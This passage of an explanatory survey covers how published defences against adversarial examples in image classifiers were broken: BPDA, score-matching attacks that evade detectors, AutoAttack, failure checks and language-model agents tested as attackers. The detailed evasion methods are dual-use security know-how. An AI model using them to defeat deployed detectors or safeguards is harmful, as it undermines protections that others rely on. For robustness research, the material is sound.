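The method requires that g(h(z)) = h(z), which Defense-GAN's inexact search does not quite satisfy. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to use BPDA against the defence as built, and this was much less successful. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, whose inventors had ruled out attacks on the full system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoided both problems by treating the entire cleaning process as if it returned the image unchanged.

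### Maximising the wrong quantity

Good gradients help only if the attacker maximises the right loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that several of the evaluations they examined in 2020 had the deeper fault of using a loss that was not consistent with success. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser guaranteed to find the highest value within the budget can return an image that the model classifies correctly.

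Suppose a system scores every image on three labels and picks the label with the highest score. The image shows a cat and, for simplicity, the budget allows only two altered versions, A and B.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Highest wrong score | Dog's lead over the best other label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | cat |
| A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | −2 | cat |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | +1 | dog |

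An attacker who maximises the highest score among the wrong labels picks A, where that score is 6. The classifier still outputs "cat", because the cat score has risen too. An attacker who instead maximises dog's lead over the best other label picks B, and the attack succeeds. More steps, more restarts or better gradients would only make the first attacker arrive at A more reliably.

The original evaluation of the adversarially trained detectors contained this mistake. In one version of the defence, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the attack maximised the highest score among the wrong detectors. In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and only that label's detector checks the image. Once the classifier was fooled, the attack still raised whichever wrong detector scored highest. If the classifier said "dog" and the attack was raising the score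 for "ship", the change in that score had no effect on whether the defence accepted the image.

Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time. Against the version with the separate classifier, they first made the classifier choose that label by a small margin, then raised the matching detector's score. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels, with 100 steps each, and most of the reported robustness disappeared.

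An attack can succeed without a consistent loss, though. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues knew that the average of the three outputs gave an inconsistent loss, but they attacked it anyway because it was the simplest option. The attack worked so well that they saw no need for a better loss.

### k-Winners-Take-All: gradients masked on purpose

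Most defences that obfuscate gradients seem to do so by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All does so by design. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer (the top tenth, in the version with the best reported results), so a tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept and make the output jump. Its paper reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, of 13.1% for an otherwise ordinary network using the defence and 50.0% for one that was also adversarially trained.

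They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because such transferred images typically succeed less than half the time and so can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack.

The re-test began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the loss near an ordinary image showed why. The loss had short flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, all within changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient at any point describes only the stretch containing that point, and gives an attack no useful information beyond it.

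But Tramèr and colleagues averaged out the jumps by estimating the overall slope of the loss at each step from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 0.16%. The attack is slow, needing around two million evaluations per image, but it is conceptually no harder than EOT.

Adversarial training does far better than 0.16% without k-Winners-Take-All, so adding the defence made it worse. If a defence blocks the attack used to generate the training examples, the network trains on weak examples and doesn't learn to resist a better attack. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net both damaged adversarial training in this way.

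### A detector evaded by matching internal scores

*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector based on the idea that noise upsets adversarial images more than ordinary ones. It looks at the raw scores in the network's last layer and computes the lead of the predicted label over each other label. Then it adds random noise to the image many times and measures the average lead again. It rejects the image if

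lead(x) − E[lead(x + noise)] > τ

for any other label, where τ is a threshold set to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose the threshold τ is 1. On an ordinary picture of a dog, the lead of "dog" over "cat" might be 4 without noise and 3.5 with it, a drop of 0.5. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, so its images have very large leads, say 25, which noise reduces to 15, a drop of 10. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works and stops right at the boundary between two labels. Its lead might be 0.1, which noise turns into −3, a drop of 3.1. The detector catches both attacks because both drops are greater than τ.

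The inventors also combined PGD with EOT to find images that still fool the model despite the noise. This was sensible, but the attack still maximised the ordinary loss, so the leads remained suspiciously large.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x* from another class and altered the original until the network's raw scores z matched it, minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖².

An adversarial image whose scores match those of an ordinary dog picture also has an ordinary lead. Images made this way fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of them, compared with the reported 71.4%. A much slower version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. Averaging over the noise while matching the scores reduced detection to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary pictures. The original evaluation had also used EOT, but with the wrong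 objective.

### A complicated defence with one part that mattered

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* described a defence with three neural networks. For every possible label, it encodes the image into ten random vectors and decodes each one into both an image and a label. It then combines four terms: how badly the decoded image matches the input, how badly the decoded label matches the candidate label, and two terms for how probable the random vector is. A detector also rejects images with unusual output probabilities. The original paper's attacks could not reduce accuracy to zero, even with unreasonably large perturbation budgets of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10.

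Tramèr and colleagues first tried more steps and more samples, without success. They then tried plain random noise, and on MNIST a few thousand tries per image brought the accuracy below 50%. This worked because the classifier was so variable that it mislabelled the same unaltered picture on 5% to 10% of attempts. An attacker could submit a picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

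For a more solid attack, they compared the four terms and found that three hardly differed between labels, so only the mismatch between the decoded label and the candidate affected the answer. Standard PGD on that term alone, with 100 random vectors instead of ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (at a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). The attack was not designed to evade the detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

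The re-testers first tried to fool the detector as well as the classifier by directly minimising the quantity the detector measures, but this was slow and didn't work. They succeeded by matching internal features instead. On CIFAR-10 the defence starts with a ready-made network that extracts features from the picture, and an image whose features matched those of another class got past every later stage, so the attack succeeded 100% of the time. On MNIST each adversarial image worked about 90% of the time. The failures came from the classifier's own unreliability, and the images always worked once the re-testers held its random numbers constant.

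### Sabre: one line of code

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a defence that filters an image by frequency and then reconstructs it. Its evaluation failed because of a bug. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, first challenged the reported figures, which included more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That accuracy is impossible because no pixel is further than 0.5 from the middle of the scale, so an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. With ten classes and identical images, a classifier gets only about 10% right.

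The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. The inventors replied that the defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. But even if that is true, the attacks they used were less effective than leaving every picture unchanged.

The original evaluation went wrong because its code wrapped the defence's image transformation in BPDA, so the attack followed an approximate gradient when it should have used the real one. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line to remove the wrapper, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

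The inventors answered that their first release had been incomplete, and published new code with a component that the paper had not mentioned. This component rounds pixel values to whole numbers at a budget of 0.3 and to one decimal place at 8/255. The attack now needed BPDA, which the code left out. Adding it, again in one line, broke the defence a second time. A third version followed in late May, with changes to about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one of them.

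The inventors said they left the new component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space was short. Carlini objects that if the defence fails without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component is unimportant, it can't be what makes the defence secure. His objection seems right. Only his side of the correspondence is told at length, but the result doesn't depend on his account, because he published the lines he changed in the first two versions and anyone with the code can try them.

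### Why familiar tools gave wrong answers

In 2018 the attackers had an advantage because BPDA was new. By 2020 evaluators no longer had that excuse. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied with techniques from the existing literature, and they conclude that the problem was how people used those techniques.

Sometimes the inventors had stopped their attack too early. For the group of networks trained to disagree with one another, they had run PGD for ten steps, which left 48% accuracy. The re-testers first changed only the attack's settings. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. They then used a different existing attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and this eliminated the remaining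 accuracy.

In other cases the inventors used a standard loss on a model it no longer suited. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* changed how a network is trained, so that the winning label scored near 0 and the others near −200. The standard loss converts scores to probabilities through the exponential function, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is so small that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as zero. Standard attacks left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the network classifies an image by finding the nearest of ten fixed points, one for each label, so Tramèr and colleagues moved the image towards each wrong point in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

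Some of the original evaluations used attacks that were too complicated to work. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* attacked its own detector using a sum of four loss terms, two of which needed BPDA, with little means of balancing them. The detector rejects images that are too sensitive to noise or too far from the boundary between labels. Researchers who later re-tested it made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it in a straight line towards the original until it passed both checks.

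Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to these weak evaluations. Those papers usually presented the attack that finally worked but not how the researchers found it, so people who built defences copied the attack without learning how to adapt it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The re-tests were also harder than they look in hindsight. Each attack was simple once somebody had understood the defence, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

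None of these cases shows how common a particular fault is among defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues list inconsistent losses as an issue for five of their thirteen defences, but they chose the thirteen to be different from one another, so five in thirteen is not an estimate of the overall rate. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 paper that met their criteria, so seven in nine is the actual rate of obfuscated gradients in that group, though the rate may be different in other years or at other conferences. Sabre is a single paper whose figures were visibly impossible, and nobody knows how many evaluations contain similar bugs but produce believable numbers.

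## Can the testing be standardised or automated?

Researchers often test their own defences badly, so a standard test that anyone could run would be useful. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no such test could replace an adaptive attack, because adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. For each of the thirteen defences they studied, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the defence might fail, and wrote a loss function to exploit that weakness. When the attack fell short, they revised the guess and the loss function. They drew out six lessons that applied to several defences, but even the most widely applicable, to attack the whole defence and not a simplified copy, was relevant to only seven of the thirteen.

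This result is partly due to the sample. The thirteen defences were deliberately varied, so an attack on one was unlikely to work on the next. Many published defences are much more alike. When Carlini and colleagues collected defences for AutoAdvExBench, they found dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences don't matter to an attacker. A standard test might therefore work on most defences but fail on the unusual ones.

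### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, which matters because a badly chosen step size can make a weak model look robust.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget ε, enough to cross the whole allowed region. If the attack has 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a check if either of these is true:

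- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size didn't change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. It therefore searches widely at first and more finely later.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. With the usual one, cross-entropy, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero when the network's raw scores are far apart. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the raw scores directly. With z for the scores, y for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

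DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 2 and 1. The DLR loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, neither its answers nor the DLR loss changes, but the scores are then so far apart that an attack using cross-entropy gets no gradient.

The new DLR loss strengthened the attack more than Auto-PGD's new step sizes did. On 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

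AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

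The table shows why it needs all four attacks. It gives the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Each model is labelled with its paper's first author.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (adversarial training) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
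| Atzmon | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Kim | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao (k-Winners-Take-All) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack left Pang's model with 89.48% accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. FAB had no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy was 79.28% with or without the attack. The DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. It came within 12 percentage points of the best attack on every deterministic model, while each of the others was at least 59 points worse than the best on some model.

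Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher, and its inventors had run an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts. Nobody adapted AutoAttack to any of these defences, so a fixed test would have exposed many of the worst claims before publication.

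AutoAttack can also be very accurate. One MNIST model in the sample has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 points. This is only one model on an easy dataset, but few other measurements have a lower bound so close to the measured value.

### Where AutoAttack goes wrong

AutoAttack is unreliable when breaking a defence requires an attack that isn't one of its four attacks. It reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All only to 18.5%, whereas the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence reduced it to almost zero.

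Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran both versions of Auto-PGD on seven defences with faulty original evaluations, using 100 images for each. The results varied greatly:

- Both versions reduced accuracy to 0% for the group of networks trained to disagree with one another.
- Both left 12% for a defence that transforms each image at random. An attack that averaged over the randomness left 0%.
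- Neither could run directly on a defence with JPEG compression, because it isn't differentiable. Images made for the undefended network left 51% and 70%. An attack with BPDA left 1%.
- On a detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, cross-entropy left 3%, but DLR, usually the more reliable loss, left 68%.

Pintor and colleagues didn't include FAB or Square Attack in this comparison, so the full suite might have done better. Still, none of the suite's four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

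Randomised defences may need a modified version of the AutoAttack suite. Croce and Hein tested nine randomised models. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, whose images lie so close to the boundary between labels that a little randomness makes them fail. They used the ordinary attacks on the other six, whose randomness had little influence. For all nine, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. But the tester has to know that the defence is randomised and choose the right version. AutoAttack now displays warnings when it detects randomness or zero gradients.

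Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. A low score refutes a defence's claim of robustness, while the meaning of a high score depends on the network. It is good evidence of robustness if the network is deterministic and differentiable and has no detector, since AutoAttack's four attacks suit such networks well. If the defence has an unusual component, a high score may only mean that the component blocked these particular attacks.

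Researchers don't always keep to this distinction. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and describes it as a response to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. AutoAttack follows the guide's advice to use varied attacks, but the guide also recommends adaptive attacks, which a suite with fixed settings can't provide.

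Some researchers have also automated the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that automatically combines AutoAttack's components. Yao and others developed Adaptive AutoAttack, which also tries different settings and loss functions. According to Pintor and colleagues, it beats AutoAttack by some margin but takes far more computation. Both methods choose among parts that people have already written, so they can find a better combination but can't be expected to invent a new loss for a new detector.

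### Testing the attacks themselves

A standard test also depends on the code that implements it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran each one on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image.

They scored each attack over a whole range of budgets. For every image they took the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and treated these changes as the work of one ideal attack. They then plotted the model's accuracy against the budget, once for the ideal attack and once for the attack they were scoring. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, so the area under its curve is smaller. The score is

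(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so that their product is 0.09. If the ideal attack's area is 0.03 and the other attack's is 0.045, the score is 0.045/0.06, or 75%.

Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, and its targeted version scored 97.6% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several. However, different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. Under the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the ART library's version 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it used up its allowed computation before it had tried smaller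 changes. A tester with no limit on computation might see a smaller difference.

The original code sometimes did worse than a later version. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, it scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Pintor and colleagues had earlier found a different fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image the attack had reached, even if that image failed and an earlier one had succeeded.

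*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, advises testers to check an attack's implementation carefully before relying on it. A high score in AttackBench shows that an attack and its code work well on the nine models. But the ideal attack is only the best of those tested, so if all of them miss the same weakness, the scores won't reveal it. Testers also can't use the ranking to judge whether an attack suits a defence that isn't among the nine.

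### Signs that an attack has failed

Instead of standardising the attack, a tester can look for evidence that it isn't working. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
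- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't reach 100% success. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

These checks take little work, and some need only the figures in a published paper. Sabre's reported accuracy at a budget of 0.5, for instance, was plainly impossible. Athalye and colleagues did not say what share of faulty evaluations the signs detect, and warned that the signs may not cover every case of masked gradients.

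The signs can also appear when a defence is sound. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beats all three gradient-based attacks by at least 11.9 points on k-Winners-Take-All, which does hide its gradients. But Square Attack also beats them on eight of the nine MNIST models, including the one with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%. There the difference is less than one point, which suggests that the gradient attacks could be slightly stronger, not that the defence is broken.

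Pintor and colleagues turned this sort of inspection into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure. Four examine the attack during or after its run, and two examine the loss around the image before the attack or after a fix.

| The check raises an alarm if | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over many draws |
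| The attack's final image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Write a loss that covers the whole defence |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails | Change the loss |

At least one check flagged each of the seven faulty evaluations, and none flagged the two sound ones, which tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. When Pintor and colleagues applied the remedies, accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, and from 75% to 3% for a detector called Deep Neural Rejection.

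The result of seven out of seven is limited evidence for the checks, because Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose evaluations they already knew to be wrong. They also ran the checks on Auto-PGD attacks against six more models from leading venues. The last check raised an alarm for all six, and they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. This is a fair criticism of the attacks, but it doesn't show that the models are weak. One of the six, by Carmon and others, kept 59.5% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, only three points below its reported figure.

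If no check raises an alarm, the tester has ruled out only six known faults. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can't prove that a program has no bugs. They also acknowledge that the last two remedies in the table are hard to automate. Software can detect that an attack has the wrong loss, but a person still has to understand the defence well enough to write a better one. On this point their results support Tramèr and colleagues.

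### Planting an adversarial example

A failed attack is ambiguous because the tester doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, removed this ambiguity by altering the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For an ordinary classifier, the test works like this:

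1. Take one test image and generate many slightly altered copies. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget and some lie exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original image and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the limit.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it can't, skip this image.
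5. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the original image.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this test on many images and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the normal version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the other version the attack must find examples the detector rejects. A good attack should pass both.

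The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the test led to new breaks of the other two. For one of these, a defence by Sarkar and others, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other, a detector by Yang and others, fell from 99% to below 12% once the attack took the detector into account.

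The test missed two faulty evaluations. EMPIR's evaluation used a sound attack incorrectly. The attack pushed each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the altered network always labels the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were so easy to find that even random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

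An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Better attacks eventually broke all thirteen defences, but four of those attacks also scored below 95%. Even stronger attacks than those four probably exist.

The tester also has to decide how difficult to make the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The result counts only if the attack then does much better than random guessing. Passing shows that the attack can find an adversarial example in a network very similar to the defended one. This is stronger evidence than the absence of warning signs, but adversarial examples in the defended network may be harder to find. Defences with an unusual last layer need a version of the test designed for them, so the test is only partly standardised.

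### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues' procedure consisted of reading, guessing, programming and revising, which a language model can at least attempt. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how well language models did this. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, contains the 51 working implementations described earlier, which they had filtered from 612,495 papers. They added 24 versions of known defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

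The attacker receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on ordinary images. General-purpose programming agents, which let a language model write and run code repeatedly, broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built their own agent and divided the job into four tasks. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations the agent completed each task for, using two models from Anthropic.

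| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions (75%) but only about 13% of the real implementations. (Carlini and colleagues give the count as six of 51 in the text, which is nearer 12%, and as nine, or 17%, in a figure caption.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real implementations, breaking 11 of 51 (21%), but broke only 13 of the teaching versions. Performance on the teaching versions was therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code.

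Many of the failures were programming problems, so they aren't evidence that adaptive attacks are hard to automate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 real implementations, and on 20 of them it got stuck before it had a usable version of the defence to attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

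Other failures do support Tramèr and colleagues. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the models never found a fix. In one case a model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixels. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence didn't significantly improve the results, so they couldn't yet use a known solution.

These scores describe models available in early 2025, and later models may score higher. Carlini and colleagues point out that scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. Breaking defences also suits automation, because a program can measure the defence's accuracy after every attempt. At $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, an agent can try to break many more defences than human experts have time for. Carlini and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark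 to defences against jailbreaks.

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated is well supported for fixed suites and for searches over existing attacks. The evidence is much weaker for agents that can read a defence and write a new attack, since the 2025 results mostly show what those particular models couldn't do. If an agent breaks a defence, anyone can check the altered images, and the result counts as much as a human researcher's. If it fails, the tester needs to know whether it ever got the defence running, since an agent can get stuck on an old software library and never test the defence.

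## Defences that have held up: adversarial training and proofs

The only two defences that matched their inventors' claims in the re-tests of 2017 to 2022 were both forms of adversarial training. Certified defences give a guarantee, but for smaller changes to the input and with greater trade-offs.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training chooses a network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

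min over θ of  E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here E is the average over training images x with labels y, and δ is the attacker's change. For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for changes that raise the loss. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack starts from scratch on the next batch because the network has changed.

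The toy classifier in the first section spread its weight over all 3,072 numbers, and an attacker could push a cat's score from 0.5 down to −0.46. Suppose a second classifier gives 100 of the numbers weights of size 0.1 and the rest zero weight. It gives the same cat a lower score, 0.4, but the attacker can shift that score by only 8/255 × (100 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31, so the answer stays "cat". In this example, ordinary training would tend to produce the first classifier and adversarial training the second. Robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures because the second classifier leaves out weak evidence that helps on them but that an attacker could reverse.

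In a deep network, PGD only approximates the maximum, so a better attack might find a higher loss. The method still survived re-testing, partly because the finished model is an ordinary differentiable network, with no added component to round, randomise or clean the input. Its gradients are therefore as useful for testing the model as they were for training it. Athalye and colleagues note that their attacks succeeded on some images, though not often enough to refute the claim, and that the original evaluation had already checked for all five of their warning signs.

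The claim was also modest, since an accuracy of 47% means that the attacker succeeds more than half the time, and the figure holds only for one budget and one distance measure. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy under attack of a small adversarially trained network, a ResNet-18, fell from 68.88% at a budget of 4/255 to 49.12% at the 8/255 it had trained on, and to 11.97% at 16/255.

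Athalye and colleagues added two reservations in 2018: adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet, and training on ℓ∞ changes gave only limited protection against other kinds. Later models have largely overcome the first problem, but the second remains. The same ResNet-18 kept 59.98% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of 0.5, while a ResNet-18 on RobustBench's ℓ2 track kept 67.68%. The two networks differ in other training details, so the comparison is rough.

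### Why adding a defence can make things worse

Thermometer encoding, ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All weakened adversarial training because they obscured the gradient used by PGD, the training attack. PGD therefore found perturbations whose loss was far below the inner maximum in the formula.

The same thing can happen without any added component if the trainer uses a single-step attack. These attacks make adversarial training much faster, but sometimes the network learns to resist only them and loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method collapsed this way in about half its runs until its inventors added a safeguard.

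MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training has finished. Amini and colleagues freeze the network's weights, measure the mean and standard deviation of the signals in each channel, and insert a step that replaces any signal close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, every value from 0.15 to 0.65 becomes 0.4. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The gradient is zero within the threshold, and Amini and colleagues point out that this would obstruct training if the step were there from the start.

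A zero gradient also obstructs an attacker, so the gain from MeanSparse needs more scrutiny than the gain from the training underneath it.

### From 47% to 75%

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only types of model that a standard attack should evaluate reliably, which excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation for every input. The table shows how the best scores on CIFAR-10 have risen at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for Zhang). Each model is again named after its paper's first author.

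| Model | Year | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Peng | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini (MeanSparse) | 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The first row is lower than the 47% measured in 2018 because AutoAttack is stronger than the attacks used then. Since that first model, the share of images on which attacks succeed has fallen from 56% to 25%. Much of the improvement came from additional training data. Two entries from October 2020 share an architecture, but the one trained with extra images scores 65.87% and the other scores 57.14%.

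MeanSparse still led the leaderboard when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it in July 2026. It had taken first place by adding 1.57 points to the score of Bartoldson's model. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they tested whether this explains the gain. Their ResNet-18 showed a similar improvement under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They also wrote an adaptive attack that avoids changing signals inside the blocked bands. At the wider of two settings, this attack left the network with 55.26% accuracy, compared with 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse.

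This is better evidence than many earlier defences had, but it has gaps. The MeanSparse paper reports both tests only for the small network, and the adaptive attack still follows gradients through the blocking step. BPDA, which would compute gradients as if that step returned its input unchanged, is the obvious attack to try. On a network without adversarial training, MeanSparse left 0.01% accuracy at 8/255, so it provides almost no robustness by itself. The 73.71% accuracy of the adversarially trained network without MeanSparse is the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

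### What the robustness costs

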